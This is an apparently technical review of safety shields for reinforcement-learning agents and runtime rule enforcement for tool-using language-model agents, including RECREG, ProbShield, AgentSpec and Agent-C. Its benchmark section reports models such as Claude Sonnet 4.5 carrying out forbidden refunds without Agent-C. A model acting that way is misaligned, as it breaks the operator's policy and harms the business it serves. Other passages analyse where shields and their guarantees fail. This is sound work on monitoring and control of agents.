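1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice in the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed this choice.
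4. If that risk is within the threshold, add the choice permanently. Otherwise, leave it out.

The resulting shield is safe at every stage, and its decisions on the logged choices match those of some saturated shield. The order of the log matters because allowing a useless risk near the beginning can leave too little of the acceptable failure probability for a valuable risk later.

The procedure can also run while the agent is operating, as long as the shield is updated only between runs. If the shield were updated during a run, each run would add the risky action on whichever branch it took at the fork, and Policy C would pass again.

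### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in the corridor, on a power-management problem and on two drone-delivery tasks. The table gives results at a 20% threshold for agents that ignored safety. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Environment | Failures without a shield | "Never" shield: allowed | Additive delta-shield: failures / allowed | Shield built from a log: failures / allowed |
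|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The delta-shield exceeded the threshold in two of the four environments because it blocked nothing. In the large drone task, it did better than the log-based shield on both measures, but this result was not guaranteed because its rule does not bound the risk of a whole run.

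The pessimistic shield was, in every task, about as restrictive as the rule of "never". In the large drone task, the optimistic shield allowed 96.7% of choices, and the agent failed in 58.6% of runs. The share of choices allowed was 1 to 12 percentage points lower with shields built during operation than with shields built from a log of a million steps.

A log-based shield helps less if the agent rarely repeats itself. With an agent that acted at random in the small drone task, it allowed 72.2% of choices, no more than the "never" shield. A version that ignored the history and recorded only states allowed 81.2% and was still safe. But with the reward-seeking agent, this version allowed only 23.9%, compared with 65.6% for the version that used the history.

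In all four environments, some policy could avoid failure completely. The tests therefore provide little evidence about settings with unavoidable risk, which are a main reason for using probabilities. The calculations also used the exact transition probabilities.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the middle of the range would allow the action, although the real risk might be 30%. A robust shield uses the worst case and blocks the action.

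*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones. It models the uncertainty as an opponent who may choose any values within the ranges at every step. The shield must keep the probability of violating a safety formula below the threshold whatever the opponent chooses.

The ranges come from samples. If 100 trials of an action never lead to a certain state, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the probability of reaching it at no more than 3.6%. But all the ranges must be right at once, so each one needs a higher level of confidence. For 1,000 unknown transitions and 95% confidence overall, the upper limit rises to 10%. With 20,000 trials instead of 100, it falls to 0.05%.

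Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved two main results:

- *Soundness.* Every policy that the shield permits meets the threshold for all probabilities within the ranges. If the ranges have a 95% chance of containing the true values, the guarantee for the real environment has the same level of confidence.
- *Optimality.* For every policy that is safe in the worst case, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward, or almost as much if the shield's risk bounds are only approximate. As the ranges narrow, the reward approaches the best that any safe policy could earn in the real environment.

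This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent gives this shield more information. Before each step, the agent must also divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. At the fork, policy A would assign the whole budget to the left and policy B would assign it to the right. Policy C would need the whole budget on both sides, which is twice what the threshold allows.

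The optimality result also requires that, if a shield works with simplified states, each history of simplified states corresponds to only one history of full states. This holds in the Pac-Man game, where the shield ignores the coins, because Pac-Man's path determines which coins are left. It seems to fail in one of the media-streaming tasks, where the shield ignores a data buffer that changes at random, although the soundness result still applies there.

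They tested the method on six tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. One task had a rule about recovery, which required the agent to reach a medic soon after touching a bomb and stay for two steps:

P≥0.99 [G(bomb → F≤10 (medic ∧ X medic))]

Shields based on single estimates often failed to meet the threshold when there were few samples. The robust shields met it in every task, and with more data their rewards came close to those of a shield that had the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the threshold, so none could be deployed.

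Each safety measurement used only 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. With so few episodes, an agent that failed 10% of the time would still appear to meet a 5% limit about one time in six, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

Two related methods also use the worst case within such ranges. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a fixed set of recorded data. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) looks for the largest number of actions a controller can allow while meeting the specification.

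Caution about unknown probabilities does not always make an agent safer. Brorholt and colleagues updated their probability ranges during training, and in an aircraft task the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs with a worst-case shield and 7.3% without one. The agent found a mediocre route early, and its frequent visits narrowed the ranges along that route. This made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. The shield gave no guarantee for whole runs, and it usually fell back on the least risky actions because none met its 5% limit.

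### Choosing and justifying a threshold

The designer should set the threshold by how much harm the people affected can accept, and use the model only to check whether that threshold is achievable. If V_min at the start is above the threshold, the designer should change the system or the task, for example by fitting better brakes or lowering the speed.

An acceptable probability of failure must also specify what it applies to, such as a single trip or a whole fleet's use. Jansen and colleagues suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of collision to 0.5%. If this limit applies to each trip and the trips are independent, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips would have five collisions on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any collision in 1,000 trips below 1%, the limit per trip has to be about 0.001%. It is therefore best to set the acceptable probability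 for the whole fleet and period of use first, then calculate the limit for a single run from it. The risk calculation must then cover the entire run.

Harms of different severity need separate limits. A single bound on the probability of collision counts a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian equally, so an agent could stay within the bound even if every collision it caused injured a pedestrian.

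A lower failure threshold requires higher confidence in the model. If a robust shield guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%, but the ranges in its model have a 5% chance of being wrong, the overall probability of failure is only guaranteed to be at most about 6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would barely improve this bound, but collecting more data and raising the confidence level would improve it more.

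The designer should also calculate how much freedom the agent has at several thresholds, because it can increase sharply from one to the next. In the corridor, the log-based shield allowed 2% of the reward-seeking agent's choices at a threshold of 5%, 20% at a threshold of 10% and 97% at a threshold of 20%. A designer who sees figures like these will be tempted to accept 20%, so it is safer to fix the maximum first. In their experiments, Jansen and colleagues instead made the shield more permissive whenever the agent stopped making progress. That may be acceptable in Pac-Man, but in a real system it would expose people to more risk when the agent found the task difficult.

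Published experiments are a poor guide to suitable values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepted a 50% chance of failure in four of their six tasks, which is reasonable for testing an algorithm but would need strong justification elsewhere.

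## Training the agent alongside its backup

An override complicates the agent's learning because the reward reflects the action the shield substituted rather than the one the agent proposed. How the learning algorithm handles these steps affects whether the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions, how fast it learns, and whether it can ever operate without the shield.

### Which action gets the reward

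After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for action a in state s a little towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose a robot proposes to go east, into the path of an obstacle, and the shield sends it north instead. The robot went north, so the estimate for north can move towards the target as usual. How to update the estimate for east is less clear.

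Alshiekh and colleagues offered two options. The first gives east a punishment, so the robot learns that the action is bad without colliding. The second gives east the same reward as north, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing east. A robot that ranks three actions can update all the rejected ones at once, which allows up to four updates from a single step.

In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues advised tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. If the algorithm then makes no update for the proposed action, an estimate for east that starts too high never falls, and the robot may propose east every time it reaches that state. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem and avoids it by relabelling, which means training the task policy as if the environment had executed the proposed action. The robot then treats east as an action that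 leads north.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, trains the agent on both the executed action and the rejected one. The executed action gets the usual target, and the rejected action gets a target of zero, with no future reward added.

| Rule | Estimate for the executed action | Estimate for the rejected action |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Moves towards the observed result | Moves towards a penalty |
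| Shared reward | Moves towards the observed result | Moves towards the observed result |
| Reward for the executed action only | Moves towards the observed result | Does not change |
| Relabelling | Does not change | Moves towards the observed result |
| Zero value | Moves towards the observed result | Moves towards zero |

The zero rule works only if rewards are never negative. If a robot loses one point per step and the goal is ten steps away, the safe route is worth about −10, so a rejected action with a value of zero looks better. In one of the tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli test RECREG, the agent loses a point whenever it fills a media buffer at the fast rate, so their convergence theorem doesn't cover that task as they define it. Adding 1 to every reward would fix this without changing which policy is best, since every episode lasts 40 steps.

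### Why the shield usually has to stay

With a shared reward or relabelling, the trained agent may still regularly propose unsafe actions because it was never penalized for them. Punishment discourages these actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include them. They conclude that the shield must stay active after training under either of their options.

A pre-shield creates the same dependence in another way. The agent never tries a forbidden action, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value or, in a neural network, depends on what the network has learned about other actions. Without the pre-shield, the agent would choose actions using these untested estimates.

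Könighofer and colleagues argue that the agent does not have to learn what the shield enforces, so the designer can use a simpler reward and learning may be faster. But if the shield might fail or an operator might switch it off, it makes sense to penalize the agent during training for proposing actions the shield rejects, and to test the agent without its shield in simulation.

### When learning still converges

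If the shield never changes, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into a single Markov decision process, in which the outcome of each proposed action depends on what the shield allows. Any algorithm that converges for Markov decision processes therefore converges to the best policy available with the shield in place.

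This argument requires that the replacement rule stay the same over time and that the agent observe the shield's state. The rule may be random, with probabilities that depend on the states of the environment and the shield and on the agent's ranking, but for any given combination of these the probabilities must not change over time. The agent needs the shield's state in the water tank because whether the command "close" takes effect depends on how long the valve has been open. An agent that observes only the water level would see the same action produce different results in what looks like the same state. For a simple ban on hitting walls, observing the robot's position is enough.

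Könighofer and colleagues repeat the first condition but also suggest loosening the shield's risk threshold as the agent improves. The convergence argument doesn't apply while the threshold is changing. A backup that learns has the same problem, because its choices change throughout training.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues wanted robots to learn safely in settings where nobody can write down a model, such as reaching for a milk carton in a fridge using camera images. Their agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a learned backup, which they call the recovery policy. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

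Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · (average of Q_risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the state s already violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy takes over when the proposed action's estimate exceeds a threshold, and it learns to choose actions with low estimates.

Before training starts, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations, which people can produce under supervision, so the agent doesn't have to cause all those violations itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks. Its ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method, and 3 times higher in an obstacle-avoidance test on a physical robot.

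These results describe average performance, and the method's safety depends on the critic's accuracy. Discounting also makes distant dangers look smaller. With γ_risk = 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 100 steps counts as a risk of only 37%.

The critic also estimates risk for the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. Suppose an action leads to a state from which the backup has a 1% chance of failing, but the usual mixture of the two policies has a 10% chance. With a limit of 5%, Recovery RL blocks the action, even though the backup's own risk is below the limit. RECREG would allow the action because its check covers only what would happen if the backup took over immediately afterwards.

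### How RECREG works

RECREG's task policy and backup both choose actions in the product of the environment and the monitor automaton. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a monitor state. If the monitor moves from q to q′ after reading the label of s′, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability as it leads from s to s′ in the environment. Otherwise the probability is zero.

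The product can be much larger than the environment. One grid has 225 cells, and a rule about reaching a medic after touching a bomb needs 22 monitor states, which gives 4,950 pairs. Because the automaton is known, the software can reuse each real step. When the robot moves between two cells, the software works out what the same move would have done in the other 21 monitor states and updates those estimates too. In a test without this technique, the backup learned slowly and the agent was much less safe.

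The backup learns from a penalty of 1 for entering a violating pair. Goodall and Belardinelli apply no discount until a violation has happened, so every run with a violation receives the same penalty whenever the violation occurs. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is then the one with the lowest probability of violation. Ordinary discounting would reduce the penalty for later violations. With γ = 0.99, a 50% chance of a violation 100 steps from now would have an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18, less than the 0.2 for a 20% chance of one right away, so the backup would choose the more dangerous course.

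At step t, the shield admits the task policy's action a only if

risk_b(s, q, a) < εₜ

where risk_b is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action a now and the backup makes every later choice. If the action fails this test, the backup acts instead.

The task policy learns with the safety-aware Bellman update, whose target is the average of r + γ max Q at the next pair for an admitted action and zero for a rejected one. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that each application of this update to the whole table shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated updates converge to a single answer, the best task policy under the step-by-step limits. That policy may earn less reward than the best policy that keeps only the total risk below ε. The update also gives a value of zero to any pair where every action fails the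 test, although the backup might get the agent past that pair to more reward.

### A budget for each step

The limits εₜ must add up to no more than ε, the total risk that the designer accepts. For a total of 0.05 over 100 steps, the simplest budget is

εₜ = 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005

so each admitted action may carry a risk of up to 0.05%. For runs with no fixed length, Goodall and Belardinelli give the series εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which allows 0.0304 at the first step, 0.0076 at the second and 0.0003 at the tenth. It is more generous than the uniform budget only for the first seven steps.

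Both budgets are strict because the test compares the risk of the entire remaining run with the allowance for a single step. In the example of the robot that has to cross three stretches of ice, the last stretch has an unavoidable 10% risk and the designer accepts 20% in total. An even split allows 6.7% per stretch. Every action before the last stretch leaves a remaining risk of at least 10%, so the shield rejects them all. The backup then takes both detours, although taking one shortcut would have kept the total risk at 19%. A uniform budget is useful mainly where the backup can bring the remaining risk close to zero from almost anywhere.

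In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running risk budget. Subtracting an action's whole future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly, so they subtract only its immediate risk and rescale the remaining budget, assuming the agent survived. If the budget is 5% and an action has a total risk of 3%, of which 1% is immediate, the new budget is 4/99, or about 4.04%.

This rule gives the agent more freedom but can let its overall risk exceed the total budget. Suppose an action has no immediate risk but a 4% chance of leading to a state where a violation is certain a few steps later. The action passes the test, and the budget stays at 5%. In the other 96% of runs, the agent can then take an action with a risk of 4.9%, which brings the overall risk to 8.7%. The main safety theorem doesn't cover the running budget, since the budget's limits can add up to far more than ε.

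### A gap in the safety theorem

The theorem requires that the backup acting alone have a risk below ε from every starting state, and that the step limits add up to at most ε. If both conditions hold, the shielded agent's total risk is at most ε, whatever the task policy does.

The proof in the appendix uses the last step t at which the shield admits a task action. If there is no such step, the backup has made every choice, and the result follows from the first condition. Otherwise, the risk after step t is below εₜ, and the risk before it is at most the sum of the earlier limits.

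Among backup actions, that bound holds only for those that follow an admitted task action, because the test for the task action already included them. No step limit covers backup actions before the first admitted task action. The only restriction on these is that the backup's risk from the start is below ε.

A small example shows that the theorem can fail as a result. A robot must first cross ice with a 4.9% risk and no detour. It then reaches a room where it can wait safely or gamble, with a 0.049% risk of a violation each time. The total limit is 5% over 100 steps, so each step's limit is 0.05%. The backup crosses the ice and would always wait in the room, so its risk from the start is 4.9% and the first condition holds. In the room, the shield admits every gamble. If the robot gambles at all 99 remaining steps, its total risk is

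1 − 0.951 × 0.99951⁹⁹ ≈ 9.4%

The same reasoning supports a corrected bound, in which the total risk is at most the backup's risk from the start plus the sum of the step limits. This bound is always less than 2ε. An engineer who wants to limit the total risk to 5% and has a backup with a 1% risk from the start can distribute 4% over the steps, or 0.04% for each of 100 steps. If the shield always allows the agent's first action, the original bound holds.

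### Three levels of knowledge

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield calculates an action's risk.

| Mode | What the shield uses | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from experience | With high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
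| Model-free | A learned table of risks | In the limit, after unlimited experience |

In the exact mode, the software computes the safest backup and all the risks before training. Only the rewards are unknown. The gap in the theorem affects this mode too, but the corrected bound holds from the start.

In the model-based mode, the shield counts how often each action has led to each state. It then uses these frequencies to calculate the risk over a fixed number of steps H, on the assumption that any excessive risk would show up within that time. To allow for an estimation error of ε′, it admits an action only if the estimate is at most εₜ − ε′. The number of visits to each combination of state and action must be of the order of

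(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong. This number is enormous even for the smallest task that Goodall and Belardinelli tested, the media buffer, which has 20 states, 2 actions and H = 5. With their settings of ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001, the calculation in their proof requires more than a billion visits to each of the 40 combinations. At the reported speed of 1,300 steps per second, that would take about a year or more, and their runs took minutes to hours. The theorem shows that enough data would make the shield reliable, but it doesn't certify the agents in the experiments.

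The model-free mode learns the risk table directly, without estimating the probabilities, and compares each entry with the step limit. It is also faster, running at about 2,600 steps per second in a small Pac-Man game, compared with 250 for the model-based mode with exact calculations and 27 with simulated ones. However, convergence requires the agent to try every action in every pair infinitely often, including the dangerous ones, which a shield that works well prevents.

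**An untrained backup gives no protection early in training.** The convergence proof starts the backup's cost table at zero, which makes every action look harmless. If the risk table starts the same way, the shield admits every action until the agent has experienced some violations. The theorem's first condition excludes this case by requiring a backup that is already good enough from every starting state, so the engineer has to obtain one from a known model, a simulator, recorded violations, or a hand-built controller such as full braking.

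Other learned methods have the same difficulty. The guarantees of *ProSh* (2025), a model-free method for agents with a risk budget, depend on the accuracy of its backup's critic. The paper leaves safety in early training to future work and proposes a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses no separate backup. Its agent learns to predict whether an action will lead to a violation at any later time, and chooses the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe. The method enforces the constraint only once the agent has learned the optimal policy.

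### Results on small tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learning modes on small grids and control tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. The table compares some of their results with those of Q-learning that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, then the average return.

| Task | Required safety | Model-free | Model-based | Fixed penalty |
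|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media buffer | 0.96 | 0.961 / −21.7 | 0.985 / −22.9 | 0.975 / −22.3 |
| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 |
| Second bridge | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.67 | 0.985 / 0.68 | 0.985 / 0.41 |
| Large grid, medic rule | 0.99 | 0.979 / 26.5 | 0.996 / 23.2 | 0.947 / 22.4 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.894 / 0.91 | 0.984 / 0.06 | 0.883 / 0.93 |

On the easy tasks, a fixed penalty did about as well as RECREG. RECREG's advantage was clearest in the large grid, where the safety rule depends on a sequence of events. (The appendix gives the target for that grid as 0.975, which the model-free version meets.)

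The limits of learned shields are clear in Pac-Man, which has 8,124 states, far more than the other tasks. The model-free agent was caught in 10.6% of episodes, over ten times the permitted rate. The model-based agent came close to the permitted rate but almost never collected the food. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such misses to the difficulty of estimation and exploration in larger state spaces. They report results for Recovery RL, the method most like theirs, only in charts, without figures in the tables.

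### ProbShield

ProbShield, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also requires known probabilities, but it handles the budget more precisely. Each state carries a safety level x, the highest probability of violation still allowed from there. The agent chooses an action and a new level x′ for every possible next state. Two conditions apply:

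- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must be at most x.
- No new level may be lower than the minimum achievable risk in that state.

In the example where the running budget failed, the agent starts with a level of 5% and takes an action with a 4% chance of leading to a state where disaster is certain. It must assign that state a level of 100%, which uses up 4 of the 5 percentage points. The level on the other branch can then be at most 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%, so the shield would block the second action, which has a 4.9% risk.

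Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that chooses according to the current state and level keeps the total risk within the limit, and that the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment. Both results hold exactly only if the minimum risks are exact. In practice, the software computes slight overestimates, because the standard method approaches the true values from below and would underestimate the risks if stopped early. The reward then approaches the optimum as the estimates improve.

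In the paper's own experiments, the agent stayed within its limit throughout training, including in a Pac-Man game that had over 100,000 states with the coins removed. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks. The method's extra choices probably slow learning, since the agent must learn how to distribute risk as well as how to act.

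Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with RECREG's exact mode:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety / return | ProbShield: safety / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media buffer | 0.96 | 0.951 / −21.4 | 0.990 / −26.0 |
| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.978 / 0.93 |
| Large grid, medic rule | 0.99 | 0.997 / 26.3 | 0.985 / 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.993 / 0.966 |

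RECREG earned more reward in every task, but in the media buffer its measured safety was 0.951, one standard error (0.009) below its target of 0.96. Chance could explain the shortfall, as Goodall and Belardinelli assume, but so could the running budget, which can exceed the total limit. This result doesn't show which explanation is right. ProbShield's measured safety also fell below its target once, in the large grid, by less than its standard error of 0.006.

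The first two comparisons are probably unfair to ProbShield. Its initial risk limit was 0.01, according to the list of settings, while the targets for those tasks allowed 0.04 and 0.05. The lower limit would explain why its agent was much safer and earned less in the media buffer task. In the last two tasks the limits match, and RECREG still earned more. Even there, the methods used different learning algorithms. RECREG used a table of values, and ProbShield used neural networks.

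### Learning from images

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what will happen after each action. Before each step, the shield uses this network to simulate 512 possible futures in which the agent takes the proposed action and the backup chooses every action after that. It looks 30 steps ahead to check a rule about oxygen, enemies and surfacing, and 50 steps ahead to check the diver rule, which has a 30-step deadline.

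The table gives average scores and violation rates over five training runs. The penalty method adjusts its penalty during training, and the earlier shield also uses a learned world model.

| Method | Oxygen and enemy rule: score / violations (× 10⁻⁴) | Diver rule: score / violations (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 2,440 / 5.30 | 2,440 / 17.9 |
| Adjustable penalty | 706 / 9.83 | 580 / 1.86 |
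| Earlier shield | 2,350 / 4.20 | 2,480 / 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 / 4.43 | 2,700 / 2.52 |

RECREG reduced violations of the diver rule by 86% without lowering the score. For the other rule the reduction was only 16%, probably because playing well already requires avoiding enemies and watching the oxygen. RECREG had the highest average scores, but the earlier shield had slightly fewer violations under both rules. For the diver rule, the difference in their scores is well within the margin of error.

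These agents have no bound on their total risk. The shield allowed a 1% risk at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the per-step limits could add up to 270. A total above 1 guarantees nothing. In three robot-navigation tasks with camera images, RECREG again performed much like the earlier shield, and improving safety substantially reduced the return. In the hardest task, where the robot had to avoid both hazards and vases, RECREG cut the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

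## Specifying fallbacks for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls. A tool is a function the agent may use, such as one that looks up an order, runs a program or sends a payment. A call is the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then writes the next call. The trace is therefore a list of calls and results, and a shield can check each call before it runs.

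Engineers rarely have an environment model for a language-model agent. Nobody has listed every state of a shop's database and everything its customers might say, so engineers can't compute a winning region for most of these systems. But an office agent, unlike a vehicle, can usually wait, because a refund that the shield blocks is just not issued. Most designs therefore start by blocking the tool call. The agent may then try again, ask a person, run a predefined action or stop.

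### Rules that name the fallback

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. In their example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may later have a colleague with the same name. The rule is:

- *Trigger:* the agent is about to make a transfer.
- *Check:* the recipient is not a verified family member.
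- *Enforce:* user_inspection.

The language has four general enforcement actions:

| Action | What happens | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| user_inspection | The agent pauses and a person approves or rejects the action | The person's judgement and availability |
| llm_self_examine | The language model receives notice of the broken rule and plans another action | The language model's judgement |
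| invoke_action | The software runs a set action with given parameters | Whether that action works in the present state |
| stop | The task ends | Whether it is safe to leave the task unfinished |

The third is closest to the named fallbacks of control engineering, such as full braking. In a driving simulator, for example, one rule triggers when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres and sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

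Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent given 750 instructions to run risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two of the 25 risk categories, which included 58 of the programs, the agent had not written the requested flaw. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%. The researchers acted as the user and let some of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

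In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped the agent from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that the language can express such rules but don't establish whether the rules would catch unfamiliar hazards.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSpec and similar defences as mostly predicates on tool calls, while many policies depend on the history of the interaction. An AgentSpec condition is an ordinary function that receives the trajectory, so it can inspect the history. But a programmer has to write that check by hand, because the language has no operators for "before" or "after".

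### Checking a refund with Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, presented such operators in a system called Agent-C. Its two main forms are:

Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂)

After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂)

The upper one means that whenever the agent calls tool P with arguments that satisfy φ₁, it must already have called P′ in a way that satisfies φ₂. For example, before the agent retrieves an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and the customer it found must own the order. The lower one requires the call to P′ to come after the call to P. Conditions can use the results of earlier calls and can also query the shop's database.

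A separate form, Forall, restricts every call to a tool. One shop policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

Forall(return(order, payment), same_method(order, payment) ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card"))

In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund on a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this refund when it ran without Agent-C, although its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, the check works as follows:

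1. The agent writes a return call with "paypal_9497703" as the payment method.
2. Agent-C queries the database. The order was not paid for with this account, so same_method is false.
3. The text "paypal_9497703" does not contain "gift_card", so the other condition is false too.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, finds that no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule. Agent-C discards the call before it runs.

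The agent then refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

How Agent-C gets a replacement depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it can read the probability of every possible next token (a short piece of text), so it can return to the tool's name or a single argument and generate again from there. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. When Kamath and colleagues used this cruder method with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, conformance stayed at 100%, but task success in the shop fell from 42.1% to 36.5% and the model needed more tokens.

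If the retries run out, Agent-C inserts a call to emit_error. This tool's only effect is to add a message to the model's context listing possible reasons for the failure. The final fallback is therefore to do nothing and let the agent plan its next step with that information. The trace still conforms because no rule mentions emit_error.

The solver checks only whether *some* continuation would satisfy the rules. If a rule requires every open file to be closed later, the solver always lets the agent open one, because a closing call could follow. It does not model whether that call would succeed, which is the same gap that made a monitor alone too late for the car at the cliff. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks the whole trace and marks the session as an error if a required call is missing. Its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without this mark.

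### Results with and without Agent-C

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported tests on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 cases for a shop and 50 for an airline. For each business, they added 17 cases in which the customer wanted something forbidden. In each cell below, the first figure is without Agent-C and the second is with it.

| Model and setting | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules | Carried out the forbidden request |
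|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% | 29.4% / 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% | 3.9% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% | 13.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% | 11.8% / 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% | 2.0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% | 5.9% / 0% |

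The last column covers the added cases, and the other two cover the ordinary ones. A task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules, so turning a rule-breaking success into a compliant one raises the middle column even if the agent solves no more tasks. With AgentSpec set to reject calls that broke the same policies, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks than with Agent-C (38.7%), but it followed the rules in only 79.3% of cases.

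Full conformance means only that an agent followed the rules as written. For example, the refund policy requires an *existing* gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". This clause does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool might. A refund to a stranger's gift card could therefore satisfy the formula but break the policy. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) add in *AgentLTL* that following a harmful procedure perfectly does not make it safe.

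### Verdicts on unfinished runs

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presented ContrAgent, in which each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee may be that the agent makes refunds only within the authorised limit.

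The formulas use LTL on finite traces because a session ends. Their propositions are simple tests with a definite answer, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether a count is below a limit. ContrAgent translates the assumption and the guarantee into separate automata. At run time, it keeps a formula for what remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event, instead of building either automaton in full. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session.

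While a session is running, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- *Fail* means that every possible continuation violates the guarantee, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- *Idle* means that every possible continuation violates the assumption, so the contract requires nothing more of the agent.
- *Active* covers everything else, including runs in which a duty is still open.

The table follows two rules through several short sessions, with no assumption about the environment.

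| Session | No refund before approval | Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund proposed first | Fail | Active |
| Approval, refund | Active | Active, with a confirmation due |
| Approval, refund, 50 other calls | Active | Active, with a confirmation due |
| Approval, refund, end | Active | Fail |
| Approval, refund, confirmation, end | Active | Active |

The shield can enforce the left-hand rule by blocking the premature refund. The right-hand rule is a liveness property, so no single call violates it. A violation becomes certain only when the session ends, and by then the customer has the money. Blocking other calls wouldn't produce a confirmation, because the agent still has to write one.

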